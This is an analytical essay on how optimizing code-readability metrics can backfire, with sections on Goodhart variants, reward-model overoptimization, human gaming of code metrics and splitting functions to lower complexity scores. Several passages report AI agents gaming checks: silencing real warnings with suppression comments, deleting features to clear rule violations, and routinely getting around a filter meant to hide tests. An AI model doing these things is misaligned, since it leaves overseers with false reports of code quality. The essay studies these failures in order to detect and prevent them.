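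A similarity requirement also keeps generated code close to a reference. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* scores the readability of rewritten code only if its structural similarity to the reference is at least 0.85.

### Causal: changing the score without changing its cause

Comment density often correlates with clarity without causing it, because careful developers tend to write comments and also to choose good names and simple structures. A generator can raise the density by inserting comments without improving the names or structure, so the code need not become clearer. The nine redundant comments in the shipping function are an example.

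Manheim and Garrabrant separate this direct manipulation of the metric from two subtler interventions. First, a regulator can act on the shared cause, for instance by giving the model more time to revise every function. This may improve both comments and clarity, but the versions no longer differ in care, so comment density becomes a worse guide to which is clearest. Second, a regulator can act on a link between goal and metric. Good design often leads to short functions, which lead to low complexity scores. A strict length limit produces short functions whether or not the design is good, so the scores no longer indicate how good the design is.

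Length creates a similar risk for complexity metrics. If complex functions take longer to read mainly because they are long, removing branches without shortening the function will lower the score but save the reader little time.

Selection does not avoid every problem of this kind. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which the metric and the goal are correlated only because they share a cause, so the correlation disappears once that cause is fixed. With code, the difficulty of the task can be such a cause, and it is the same for all 16 versions of `shipping_fee`. Manheim and Garrabrant do not count this as a causal effect, because nobody intervened, but it also starts from misunderstanding what causes the correlation.

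Testing whether changing a metric will help requires changing it and measuring the result. For comments, this means giving readers the same functions with and without the added comments and comparing how well they understand each version. Demski and Garrabrant compare skipping this step to carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

An easier precaution is to use the metric only to choose among finished versions, without showing it to the generator. A version with more comments may then also be better in other ways, because the generator had no reason to add comments just to raise its score. Showing the generator the metric may partly explain why an LLM judge gave Kadam's analyzer loop low ratings.

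### Adversarial: acting on the check itself

SonarQube ignores all warnings on a line of Java that carries the comment `//NOSONAR`. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that sorts SonarQube warnings into real problems and false alarms, fixes the problems, and silences the false alarms with the comment. This use is legitimate, but a generator told to bring the warning count to zero can put the same comment on a real problem, which lowers the count without improving the code.

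Manheim and Garrabrant call an effect adversarial when it comes from an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The regulator ties an incentive to the metric, and the agent changes something that affects the metric but that the regulator assumed would stay constant. With a static analyzer, for example, the agent can change the list of files to inspect or the thresholds in the configuration file, or add suppression comments.

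An adversarial effect can arise without any intention to deceive if the process rewards something other than what the team wants. A script that makes random edits and keeps any that reduce the number of warnings will eventually insert a suppression comment and keep it. Training on a reward works similarly, because each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever earned the score. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that a search through a sufficiently rich space will include some strategies that work against the metric, even with no outside adversary.

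In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested agents on a closely related shortcut. Wynter planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature, and asked agents running one of three Claude models to fix any problems. Each model attempted each pull request five times, for 125 runs per model. The violation disappeared because the agent had removed the new feature, usually by deleting the file, in 13 runs with the small model, 31 with the medium one and 44 with the large one. These agents had no analyzer score to improve, so the deletions show only that removing a feature is an easy way to remove its problems.

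When the agents received findings from an external checker, they removed features in fewer runs if the checker also looked for deleted files. The three models removed features in 19, 29 and 17 runs without that check, and in 7, 2 and 0 runs with it. Wynter's company makes the checker, but a separately written scorer counted the removals.

The remedy is to keep everything that determines the score out of the generator's control. A team can compute the metric with a protected copy of the configuration, count every suppression as a violation and check that the feature still works. Simple restrictions may not be enough. In experiments by Chapados and colleagues, a filter on words in file paths was meant to keep agents away from hidden tests and finished code, but on one benchmark the agents routinely got around it. On the other two benchmarks, the researchers isolated this material at the operating-system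 level, which blocked every attempt.

### How readability might respond to growing pressure

The best-known measurements of how a goal fares under increasing optimization come from reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those comparisons. As they optimized language models against the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and later fell.

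To measure the amount of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which expresses how far a model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. With d as its square root, the large model's score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. Under best-of-n sampling, R peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond α/β the result is worse than with no optimization. Sixteen samples correspond to d ≈ 1.35, and the largest test, with 60,000 samples, to about 3.2.

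With a normally distributed goal and independent normal errors, the true score would always rise with the proxy score, only more slowly, so a fall points to something other than this simple regressional effect. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal effects. They also found that larger proxies had a smaller β. They expected no adversarial effects because they considered their models too weak to produce them, but they warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models.

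In later work, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show that the achievable gain also depends on the proxy's training data. It grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization mostly exploits the proxy's errors. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter judge, up to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers, the peak gain closely followed the square root of log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases that square root by only 40 percent. Learned readability models train on ratings of hundreds or perhaps a thousand snippets, so they probably allow little useful optimization, and collecting more ratings would raise the limit slowly.

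Limiting the KL divergence does not fully prevent overoptimization either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original model and being no more useful. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization also occurs outside reinforcement learning, both when developers train directly on preferences without a separate reward model and when they only select among finished outputs.

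The comparison with code is limited because a static analyzer follows fixed rules and so has no equivalent of M. These experiments also used a model to judge general answers rather than having people read code. A comparable curve for readability would require measuring how well people understand the code after each round of optimization.

### Telling the variants apart

When a score has improved, a team can use four checks to look for the Goodhart variant responsible. The last three require a measure of readability that the generator did not optimize, such as how long readers take to make a correct change.

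1. Restore what the metric depends on. Put back deleted files, remove suppression comments, use the original configuration and calculate the score again. If the improvement disappears, the effect is adversarial.
2. Plot readability against the score. If readability rises over the range of ordinary code and drops at the best scores, the effect is extremal.
3. Undo only the edits that moved the score, for instance by deleting the added comments, and give both versions to readers. If they understand both equally well, the effect is causal.
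4. Compare the sizes of the gains. If readability rises steadily with the score but by less, as r × m predicts, the effect is regressional.

Chapados and colleagues did part of this procedure for complexity reports. Merging single-caller functions back into their callers undid many of the edits that had changed the score, but no readers compared the versions. They also withheld several measures from the agents, and most of those measures improved too on the benchmark where agents extend their own programs.

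The variants overlap, so the checks will not always give a single answer. The arithmetic `shipping_fee` is an extremal case if a ranking rule picked it from a thousand samples, and a causal one if an analyzer loop rewrote the original to remove its branches. Deleting a file produces an extreme score and also changes what the check inspects. Gao and colleagues treat causal effects as a generalization of regressional ones and expect the two to look alike in experiments like theirs.

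The adversarial variant is the least distinct of the four, since an agent can cause any of the other effects on purpose or by accident. In a reply to the essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim acknowledged that it was less clear than the others and needed more work.

Which of the four effects is present can also change as optimization continues. Demski and Garrabrant expect regressional effects to appear first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones as optimization pressure increases. An analyzer loop that passes all the checks after two rounds may therefore fail them after twenty.

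## How human teams have gamed code-quality targets

People also shape code to fit a stated target. In 1974 Gerald Weinberg and E. L. Schulman published an experiment in which five teams received the same program requirements, except for one sentence naming the team's objective: the fewest programming hours, the fewest statements, the least memory, the clearest program or the clearest output. According to an introduction published by Dorset House for a later book that Weinberg co-wrote, four teams came first on their own objective, and the team asked for the clearest program came first or second.

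If the sentence had made no difference and the rankings were independent, a result like this would occur about once in 1,600 tries. The experiment had only one team per objective, so it shows that a stated objective steers programmers but not how strongly. Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett (1999) point out in *The impact of goals on software project management* that people may still miss a goal because they make mistakes or lack the ability to reach it.

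No team in the 1974 experiment gamed its target. The team asked to write few statements did so. Gaming becomes a risk when an organization rewards one number but wants something broader.

### Why a reward on one measure moves effort

Economists have a standard explanation for this, called the multitask argument. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to know why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could pay for measured results. One of their examples is a factory that pays workers by the piece. The workers produce more pieces, but they may let quality slip or neglect the machines. In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows:

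1. A worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only one. For a developer, the measured task might be reducing analyzer warnings, and the unmeasured one making the code easy for colleagues to follow.
2. The worker can move attention freely between the tasks, and the personal cost of working depends only on the total.
3. People enjoy working up to a point. On a fixed wage, the worker puts in that comfortable amount, has no preference about how to divide it, and so divides it as the employer asks.
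4. Now the employer adds a payment for the measured task. Every hour moved to that task earns more and costs the worker nothing extra, so all the hours go there.
5. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer ends up with nothing of value. The best payment for the measured task is therefore zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time. Lateness is easy to measure and annoys homeowners, but a contractor who hurries to earn a bonus may neglect details that the contract can't specify.

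Steps 2 and 5 are extreme assumptions, and the paper also has a version without them. Suppose that for every unit of effort added to the measured task, the worker withdraws d units from the unmeasured one. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured task. An extra unit of measured effort then brings in B₁ but loses d units worth B₂ each. If the employer can measure the first task exactly, the best rate of reward equals the net value:

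reward = B₁ − d × B₂

The table shows the result when unmeasured effort is worth twice as much as measured effort (B₁ = 1, B₂ = 2).

| d | How the tasks interact | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | Measured work makes the other task easier | 1.5 |
| 0 | The tasks are independent | 1 |
| 0.25 | Measured work displaces a little of the other | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | Measured work displaces half as much of the other | 0 |
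| 0.75 | Measured work displaces most of the other | −0.5 |

In the last row, the employer should discourage the measured task, even though it is useful in itself. If the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best reward moves closer to zero in every row.

Much of the disagreement about readability metrics is about d, which is negative when work on a metric makes other improvements easier and positive when it makes them harder. Reducing a function's complexity can force a developer to understand it, which may then make it easier to choose better names. But a developer who spends the afternoon on whitespace warnings has less time to think about structure.

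In the formula, measured effort has some value, but workers can also manipulate the measure directly, which produces none. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. Writing a redundant docstring to satisfy a coverage rule is the same kind of manipulation, because it takes time and makes the code no clearer.

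The best evidence for the argument comes from outside software. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent representatives on commission, where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the theory, but it concerns how companies write contracts and does not show workers shifting their effort.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing the jobs instead of the pay. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Similarly, a team that leaves whitespace to an automatic formatter spares developers from choosing between tidying the layout and improving the design.

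### Measuring to learn and measuring to reward

*Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (Austin, 1996) brought the multitask argument to managers, with special attention to software, and included interviews with eight experts on software measurement. In the foreword, Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister define dysfunction as the measured number improving while the goal gets worse. They had thought this was a rare accident, and they write that the book convinced them it was the rule.

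Austin compares three ways of supervising a worker. Without supervision, workers divide their effort according to their own motivation. Under full supervision, the manager measures every dimension that is critical to the result. Under partial supervision, the manager measures only some of them. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) summarizes Austin as arguing that incentives necessarily become dysfunctional if any important dimension goes unmeasured. Austin adds that managers often mistake partial supervision for full supervision. A gate that checks complexity, test coverage and warnings can easily give this impression, though none of these checks measures whether a reader understands the code.

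A manager can use the same number in two ways. Motivational measurement is meant to change what people do, usually through rewards. Informational measurement is meant to show what is happening, and it works best if people behave as though nobody were measuring. A list of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10 is informational if a team uses it to decide what to review, and motivational if it affects someone's pay.

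The distinction is hard to maintain. Managers can promise to use a number only for information, but they cannot guarantee what their successors will do with it, and people prepare in case it is used against them. Other writers compare a manager to a pilot reading cockpit instruments. In Austin's version, gremlins operate both the plane and the instruments, and they worry that the pilot might replace them.

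*Software Engineering Metrics* (Kaner and Bond, 2004) takes two definitions from Austin's work that help in judging individual cases. A measurement system causes distortion if it gives employees a reason to spend time making the numbers look better instead of working toward the organization's goals. It is dysfunctional if employees end up providing less value than they would have without any measurement. A complexity limit can therefore cause some distortion and still do more good than harm. Showing dysfunction requires estimating how good the code would have been without the limit.

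### Bug counts, code size, coverage and warnings

Kaner and Bond describe in detail how teams gamed bug counts. Some companies expect the number of new bugs per week to peak early in testing and then decline smoothly, and they use this curve to predict when a product will be ready. Early in a project, testers under pressure to find many bugs tested features they already knew were broken and reported several variants of what was probably the same fault. Later, when the count was supposed to fall, they reran old tests that the program had passed many times. Programmers and project managers closed reports as duplicates or user errors, and some sent the testers to training sessions or to the movies.

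At one client site, staff wrote new bugs on sticky notes and kept them on the inside wall of a cubicle until the official bug count was low enough to add them. This worked fairly well, but some notes fell off at night and the janitor swept them away.

Kaner saw most of these practices as a consultant, and some came from a report by Doug Hoffman, who had also consulted for software companies. Their accounts are good evidence that such gaming happens, but they don't show how common it is. Erik Simmons reported using the curve successfully at Intel, but Kaner and Bond reply that it rests on false assumptions, such as that all bugs are equally easy to find and that fixes never introduce new ones. Gaming also makes an accurate prediction weak evidence for the model, because a team that adjusts its reports to fit the curve makes the prediction come true.

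Code size has a longer history as a target. Kaner and Bond list code size divided by programming time among the common measures of programmer productivity. Suppose a second shop needs the same tariff as `shipping_fee` with one fee changed. A developer can copy the 18 lines in a minute or spend several minutes adding a parameter. The copy scores far higher on lines per hour, but the next change to the tariff will need two edits instead of one. In the 1974 experiment, the team asked to minimize statements ranked first on that objective, which is controlled evidence that code size responds to a stated target. The experiment did not test whether programmers pad their code when a manager rewards length.

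Test coverage is the share of the code that runs during testing. A high number seems reassuring, but running a line is different from checking its result:

```python
def test_shipping_fee():
    shipping_fee(Order("US", 30))
    shipping_fee(Order("US", 10, express=True))
    shipping_fee(Order("US", 10))
    shipping_fee(Order("FR", 30, express=True, member=True))
    shipping_fee(Order("FR", 10))
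```

If `express` and `member` are false by default, these five calls run every line of `shipping_fee` and take every branch in both directions, so coverage is 100 percent. The test contains no assertions to check the fees, so it would pass even if every fee were wrong, as long as the function didn't crash.

Practitioners commonly warn about this kind of gaming. *You get what you measure*, an article from the software consultancy Xebia, argues that the harder managers push a coverage target, the more they risk gaming and the neglect of whatever they don't measure. This is professional opinion, not a measure of how common the gaming is. Counting tests without assertions would not settle that, because some developers write them to check that code runs without crashing. A researcher would also need to know whether such tests became more frequent after a team introduced a target.

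Limits on individual functions and classes encourage developers to restructure code to fit them. A function with 11 decisions has a cyclomatic complexity of 12 and fails a limit of 10. Splitting it into two functions with 5 and 6 decisions gives scores of 6 and 7, which pass even if neither half makes sense alone. A limit on the number of methods per class has the opposite effect, encouraging developers to merge methods that should be separate. The evidence that people do this purely to pass a check is mostly anecdotal, and the motive is rarely clear from the edited code, because splitting a long function is also good practice.

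Warning counts are the easiest of these metrics to lower without changing what the code does. According to *Quieting the Static* (2023), a study of suppressed warnings, most modern analyzers let developers silence warnings through configuration files or code annotations. They offer this because false positives (warnings about problems that don't exist) are common and can bury the useful warnings. A suppression therefore normally means the developer thinks the warning requires no change.

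A quality gate can't distinguish a good suppression from a bad one. Suppose an analyzer reports 40 warnings, of which 10 are false. A careful developer fixes the 30 real problems and silences the 10 false warnings, while a hurried one silences all 40. Both reach zero warnings and pass. To tell them apart, someone has to remove the suppressions, rerun the analyzer and judge each warning that comes back.

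*Quieting the Static* describes warning suppression as a feature that evaluations of static analyzers still overlook. An evaluation that counts only the warnings left visible will overstate how clean a project is and how well the tool persuades developers to fix their code.

### The case for thresholds

Thresholds have advantages. The 1974 experiment suggests that people who receive a clear objective tend to meet it, and the team asked for a clear program did well at producing one. A limit also stops exerting pressure once the code passes. Under a complexity limit of 10, a developer gains nothing by reducing a function's complexity from 9 to 3 and can return to what the metric misses, whereas a bonus for every point of reduction would keep drawing attention to the metric.

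The exact limit is usually arbitrary. Xebia asks why a team should aim for 80 percent coverage and not 82, but still finds metrics useful and recommends choosing several that complement each other. Austin's analysis suggests that additional metrics help only to the extent that they cover a critical dimension the existing ones miss, which a fourth way of counting branches does not.

A common recommendation is to use metrics as prompts for discussion instead of as targets. The software consultancy Industrial Logic argues in *metrics mislead* that metrics are valuable for understanding but not for control. It also notes that gaming is not always intentional. Teams without the skills or tools to fix the underlying problem may drift into habits that improve the numbers but not the code. In that case, a stricter gate will strengthen the habits, and teaching people to restructure code is more likely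 to help.

Kaner and Bond describe how some test managers respond to a fall in new bugs by trying other techniques, looking for new risks in the product or bringing in people with different skills. The count still drops eventually, when the testers run out of good ideas, but by then it is better evidence about the product. Kaner and Bond also argue that a metric needs more validation when more depends on it, so an imprecise measure can be valuable for private coaching among friends.

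The evidence that discussing metrics works better than setting targets is still thin, consisting of theoretical arguments and accounts from experience, without a comparison group. Kaner and Bond propose that managers read samples of a tester's work against a written checklist, but they knew of nobody who had fully implemented the idea. A proper test would give two sets of teams the same metrics, used as a gate in one set and as material for review meetings in the other, and then measure how quickly other developers could change the resulting code.

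### When the author is a model

Several limits on human gaming are weaker for code generators, including volume. A developer who games a complexity limit does it in the few functions that happen to fail that week, whereas the agent that Hagatulah and colleagues tested refactored 24,620 programs. An editing habit that satisfies the metric without helping the reader can spread through a whole codebase before anyone has read much of the result.

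Speed also matters, because people usually need time to find easy ways to satisfy a metric, which gives managers a chance to notice and change the rules. A code generator revising its output against an analyzer can go through twenty rounds without a person looking at any of them.

Generators can also take a check more literally than people do. Most developers know what a rule is for and would hesitate to delete a new feature to remove a style violation. When Wynter asked agents to fix such violations, the agents sometimes deleted the feature.

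A developer who passes a gate with obscure code may have to explain it to a reviewer or change it next month. This gives developers another reason to write readable code even if nobody measures or rewards it, much like the internal motivation in Austin's analysis. A code generator normally does neither. Its loop ends when the analyzer has no more findings, and whoever maintains the code later has to do the extra reading. Agents that repeatedly extend their own programs, as in one of the benchmarks used by Chapados and colleagues, do have to work with their earlier code, but a complexity report still gives them no information about how hard it was to understand.

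Models are easier to measure than people in one respect. Employees who know about a metric guess how managers will use it and adjust in advance, which is why Austin considers purely informational measurement so difficult in organizations. A generator can't adjust to a metric that never enters its prompt, feedback or training. Well-known metrics may already have influenced a model through earlier training, so a team would do better with its own metric. The team can learn from scoring generated code with that metric, as long as it doesn't also use the scores to choose between versions or to train the next model.

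## Splitting functions to lower complexity scores

A code generator can bring a function under a complexity limit by removing decisions from it or by moving some of them into another function. Only removing them requires understanding what the function does. Either approach satisfies a per-function limit because analyzers score each function separately. The usual way to move decisions is Extract Method, which turns a block of code into a new named function and leaves a call in its place.

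### What Extract Method conserves

Suppose a function has d decision points, and Extract Method moves a block containing k of them into a new function. The call that replaces the block adds no decision. The old function's cyclomatic complexity falls from d + 1 to d − k + 1, and the new function scores k + 1. Subtracting one from each score and adding the results gives

(d − k) + k = d

which is the number of decisions before the split. The same argument covers every further extraction, so for a program with D decisions in n functions,

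sum of (complexity − 1) = D

sum of complexity = D + n

Extract Method increases the number of functions, n, but doesn't change the number of decisions, D, so the plain sum of the scores rises by one for every new function. The highest score falls if the extracted block contains some but not all of the original function's decisions.

The proof assumes that the block occurs only once and does not end the outer function early. If the same k decisions appear in three places and one new function replaces all three copies, the program has 2k fewer decisions and really is simpler. If the block contains a `return`, the caller may have to test whether the helper has already produced the answer, which adds a decision.

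Under a complexity limit of L, each function can hold at most L − 1 decisions, so a program with D decisions needs at least D / (L − 1) functions, rounded up. `shipping_fee` has seven decisions, so it needs at least two functions under a limit of 6, four under a limit of 3 and seven under a limit of 2. A generator can meet any of these limits without removing a decision.

Moving a block into a new function can lower total cognitive complexity, because the block loses the nesting points it got from the surrounding code. Extracting a block at nesting depth m lowers the total by m points for every structure in the block that is scored for nesting. `shipping_fee` has three such structures at depth 1, so its total can fall from 13 to 10.

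### Two versions with the same scores

The following two versions of `shipping_fee` cut the function at the same places. This one names each piece after its part of the tariff:

```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    if order.country == "US":
        fee = domestic_fee(order)
    else:
        fee = international_fee(order)
    return apply_member_discount(order, fee)

def domestic_fee(order):
    if order.weight > 20:
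        return 25
    elif order.express:
        return 15
    else:
        return 5

def international_fee(order):
    if order.weight > 20:
        fee = 60
    else:
        fee = 30
    if order.express:
        fee += 20
    return fee

def apply_member_discount(order, fee):
    if order.member and fee > 30:
        fee -= 10
    return fee
```

This one numbers the pieces and has them share a dictionary:

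```python
def shipping_fee(order):
    data = {"order": order}
    if order.country == "US":
        step_1(data)
    else:
        step_2(data)
    step_3(data)
    return data["fee"]

def step_1(data):
    if data["order"].weight > 20:
        data["fee"] = 25
    elif data["order"].express:
        data["fee"] = 15
    else:
        data["fee"] = 5

def step_2(data):
    if data["order"].weight > 20:
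        data["fee"] = 60
    else:
        data["fee"] = 30
    if data["order"].express:
        data["fee"] += 20

def step_3(data):
    if data["order"].member and data["fee"] > 30:
        data["fee"] -= 10
```

Both versions return the same fees as the original, and their scores are identical:

| Named version | Numbered version | Cyclomatic | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| `shipping_fee` | `shipping_fee` | 2 | 2 |
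| `domestic_fee` | `step_1` | 3 | 3 |
| `international_fee` | `step_2` | 3 | 3 |
| `apply_member_discount` | `step_3` | 3 | 2 |
| Sum | Sum | 11 | 10 |

The named version takes less reading when a colleague wants to know how the member discount works. The colleague reads the six lines of `shipping_fee`, recognizes `apply_member_discount` and reads its four lines, for a total of 10 lines out of 25. The numbered version also has 25 lines, but no function name identifies the discount, so a colleague who opens the steps in order reads all of them. The numbers also wrongly suggest a sequence, since `step_1` and `step_2` are alternatives and only one of them runs for any given order.

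The dictionary causes more trouble than the names. In the named version, the call `apply_member_discount(order, fee)` shows what the discount depends on, and `fee` changes only where `shipping_fee` assigns it. In the numbered version, any step can change any entry, so a reader has to open every step to find which ones set the fee. `step_3` also crashes unless `step_1` or `step_2` has run first, and its signature doesn't show this.

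The named version has a drawback too, because `domestic_fee` accepts any order and returns 5 instead of 30 for a light parcel to France. This mistake was impossible in the original, where the country check and the fees were in the same function.

### Reading extracted methods with an eye tracker

In *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, Silva da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026) tested how extracting a method affects readers. They wrote two versions of eight short programs, one with all the logic in the main method and one with part of it in a second method with a descriptive name. Each of 32 undergraduates worked out the output of all eight programs, four in each version. An eye tracker recorded how long the students looked at the affected code, meaning the inlined lines in one version and the new method plus its call in the other.

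The table gives median times in seconds. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Program | Affected code: inlined | Affected code: extracted | Whole program: inlined | Whole program: extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorial | 62.2 | 13.1* | 81.3 | 22.1* |
| Highest grade in a list | 77.7 | 23.7* | 92.6 | 32.3 |
| Next prime | 121.2 | 53.9 | 132.6 | 61.6 |
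| Number of digits | 34.5 | 26.0 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
| Multiples of three in a list | 24.6 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| Count of even numbers | 4.7 | 9.8* | 28.3 | 36.3 |
| Sum from one to n, by formula | 8.8 | 21.6* | 15.9 | 30.9* |
| Area of a square | 2.5 | 6.9* | 7.7 | 14.9* |

Extracting a method cut the time students spent on the affected code by 78.8 percent for the factorial and raised it by 166.9 percent for the square. Over the whole program, extraction saved 59 seconds on the factorial and added 7 on the square, so the effects were less similar in size than the percentages suggest. The whole-program times are also a fairer comparison, because the affected code includes a method header and a call only in the extracted version. Across all eight programs, the difference in time was small and not significant, but students needed slightly fewer attempts to give the right output when the method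 was extracted.

The gains seem to come largely from the method names. A student who reads "calculate factorial" and sees the input 5 can work out 120 without following the loop, and one participant reported solving a task from the method's name and input alone. In interviews, though, students mentioned checking the method's body in 22 tasks and not needing to in 3. For the square's area, `side * side` is as easy to read as any name for it, so the extra method only added a jump.

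The researchers used a pilot study to refine the names of all the extracted methods in the experiment. The results therefore support splits like the named version of `shipping_fee`, but they do not measure how much harder code is to read when an extracted method has a name like `step_2`.

Preferences did not always match performance. In a survey of 58 other novices, about 85 percent preferred the extracted factorial, which matched the timings. But 55 percent preferred the extracted square and 41 percent preferred the inlined one, although the students in the experiment had taken about twice as long with the extracted version. The survey and the experiment involved different people, which weakens the comparison, but the students in the experiment also found the extracted sum formula easier even though it took them longer. A generator that learned from such preferences would probably extract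 methods even where this slows readers down.

The experiment covers a narrow range of code and readers. The students averaged 12 months of Java, the programs had 6 to 18 lines, and 16 people read each version, enough to detect only large effects. They saw the code as an image, with the method and its call on the same screen. In a real project, the method may be in another file, where it takes more effort to reach, but it may also contain far more code that a good name lets the reader skip. The students also predicted the programs' output and did not have to change the code.

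Experienced developers might benefit more from extraction than novices. A good method name is a beacon, a cue that lets a reader quickly guess the purpose of code, and Silva da Costa and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices made poor use of beacons.

### Where developers choose to cut

In *How Developers Extract Functions*, Braver and Feitelson studied a more experienced group, but they recorded how people split code, not how well anyone understood the result. They merged the functions in a module from Requests, a Python library for sending web requests, into one 208-line function and asked volunteers to divide it up. Twenty-three people, many of them working developers, submitted code.

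No two participants divided the code the same way. Each participant extracted 3 to 10 functions, which contained 37 to 95 percent of the code. Of the 142 new functions, 77 began at an `if` and 31 at a `try`. Braver and Feitelson point out that cutting at such blocks is the easiest way to extract functions and does not require understanding the logic.

Extracting an `if` into a separate function lowers the original function's complexity score because the original then contains fewer decisions. These participants made such cuts without being given a complexity limit, so the same cuts in generated code are not evidence of metric gaming. To detect gaming, a reviewer has to look at the names and the data passed between the functions.

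The participants rated cohesive logic as the most important reason to extract a function, at 4.62 out of 5. Making functions as short as possible ranked near the bottom, at 2.72, yet 55 percent of the functions they extracted had between 10 and 14 lines. The short functions may be a by-product of other goals, or developers may write them out of habit. The task also encouraged extraction, since most participants extracted more code into functions than the library's original developers had.

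### The debate over function size

Much of that habit goes back to Robert C. Martin, a consultant and author. 61 percent of Braver and Feitelson's participants knew Martin's "clean code" approach, and nearly all of those said they tried to follow it. Martin advised making functions as short as possible, to the point where the body of an `if` or a loop is a single call to a function with a descriptive name. He acknowledged that this advice rested on experience and that no research supported it.

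John Ousterhout, a computer scientist at Stanford, disagrees with Martin and prefers fewer, "deeper" functions, which put a lot of functionality behind a simple interface. His book *A Philosophy of Software Design* contrasts its advice on method length with Martin's. *Clean Code* (Martin, 2025) reprints a debate the two held between September 2024 and February 2025.

By Ousterhout's standard, the original `shipping_fee` is a good function. A caller passes an order and gets a fee without knowing anything about the tariff. The named version offers callers the same thing but adds three interfaces, one of which returns wrong results for foreign orders.

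Martin considers an extraction worthwhile if the new function can have a descriptive name and does less than the original. In the forum discussion under Ousterhout's announcement of the debate, *APOSD vs. Clean Code* (2025), a reader quoted this test approvingly and disputed Ousterhout's reply that anything can be named. When a person has trouble finding a short, clear name for a block, that is a useful warning that the block does not belong together. The warning is probably weaker for a language model, which can produce a plausible name for almost any block. Renaming `step_1` to `set_domestic_fee` would pass Martin's test but leave the shared dictionary in place.

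An earlier exchange shows that good names do not prevent this problem. In the thread that begins with Leventov (2019), *Releasing the tension between "deep modules" and "small function" practices*, Ousterhout criticizes an example in which Martin turned 25 lines of code into 38 lines in nine methods. The top method, `replace`, calls one other method and then returns a variable called `stringToReplace`. Ousterhout at first wondered why it returned the original string, and eventually worked out that the other methods overwrite the variable, which is a field they share, much as the numbered steps share a dictionary.

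Kent Spillner, another participant, defended the small methods for targeted changes, such as making the code replace only the first occurrence of each symbol. A developer making that change can jump through four methods to the relevant line and ignore the other helpers. Spillner preferred the original 25 lines for finding an unknown bug, which requires reading the whole class. Ousterhout replied that making the targeted change in the original requires reading the same amount of code, without the jumps.

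Leventov would not have split Martin's example either, but described a project with functions of up to 800 lines that were a "nightmare" to work with. In such a function, a reader can't easily tell which variables a block uses on purpose. Leventov aimed for functions of at most about 50 lines. Braver and Feitelson cite a 1993 study of large COBOL systems that put the optimal procedure size at 44 statements.

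The disagreement is largely about whether a reader can rely on a function without opening it. Each extraction saves reading if they can, but otherwise adds a jump. Martin grants that extra structure has drawbacks, though in a passage about modules and indirection generally. One example from the debate is awkward for advocates of small functions. Ousterhout asked Martin to explain a prime-number generator from *Clean Code*, and according to *Discussion between John Ousterhout and Robert Martin*, a forum post that sides with Ousterhout, Martin no longer really understood the code. One program and one partisan account are weak evidence, but they suggest that a function's author can also overestimate how clear its names are.

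### Totals that resist splitting

A team can try to remove the reward for division by combining the scores of many functions. The common ways of doing so treat the two versions of `shipping_fee` identically, since these differ only in their names and in how they pass data:

| Aggregate | Original | Either split |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cyclomatic complexity | 8 | 3 |
| Average cyclomatic complexity | 8 | 2.75 |
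| Sum of cyclomatic complexity | 8 | 11 |
| Total decisions | 7 | 7 |
| Sum of cognitive complexity | 13 | 10 |
| Call depth | 1 | 2 |

Splitting functions can lower both the maximum and the average complexity score. The average is easier to manipulate because adding any trivial function lowers it. Adding ten one-line functions next to the original `shipping_fee` would lower the average from 8 to 1.6 without changing the tariff logic.

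Some measures also count a function's length. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each function's cyclomatic complexity by the square root of its number of lines to get its "mass", and defines erosion as the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. When agents repeatedly extended their own programs, erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs, and the paper describes agents as tending to patch new logic into existing functions instead of dividing it up. Agents may therefore split functions too little when left to themselves, in which case a limit on each function's complexity corrects a real fault.

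The same measure works poorly as a target because splitting functions lowers it. A 64-line function with a complexity of 16 has a mass of 16 × √64 = 128, all of it above the threshold. If it is split into two 32-line functions with complexities of 8 and 9, no mass remains above the threshold. The total mass also falls to about 96, because complexity is multiplied by the square root of each function's length. Orlanski and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the measure from the agents.

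The sum of cyclomatic complexity across functions penalizes splitting, but it penalizes the named version as much as the numbered one. A generator that minimized the sum would merge every helper back into its caller. Combining the sum with a per-function maximum pushes the generator towards the fewest functions that fit the limit. For `shipping_fee` and a limit of 3, that is four functions, and both versions have four.

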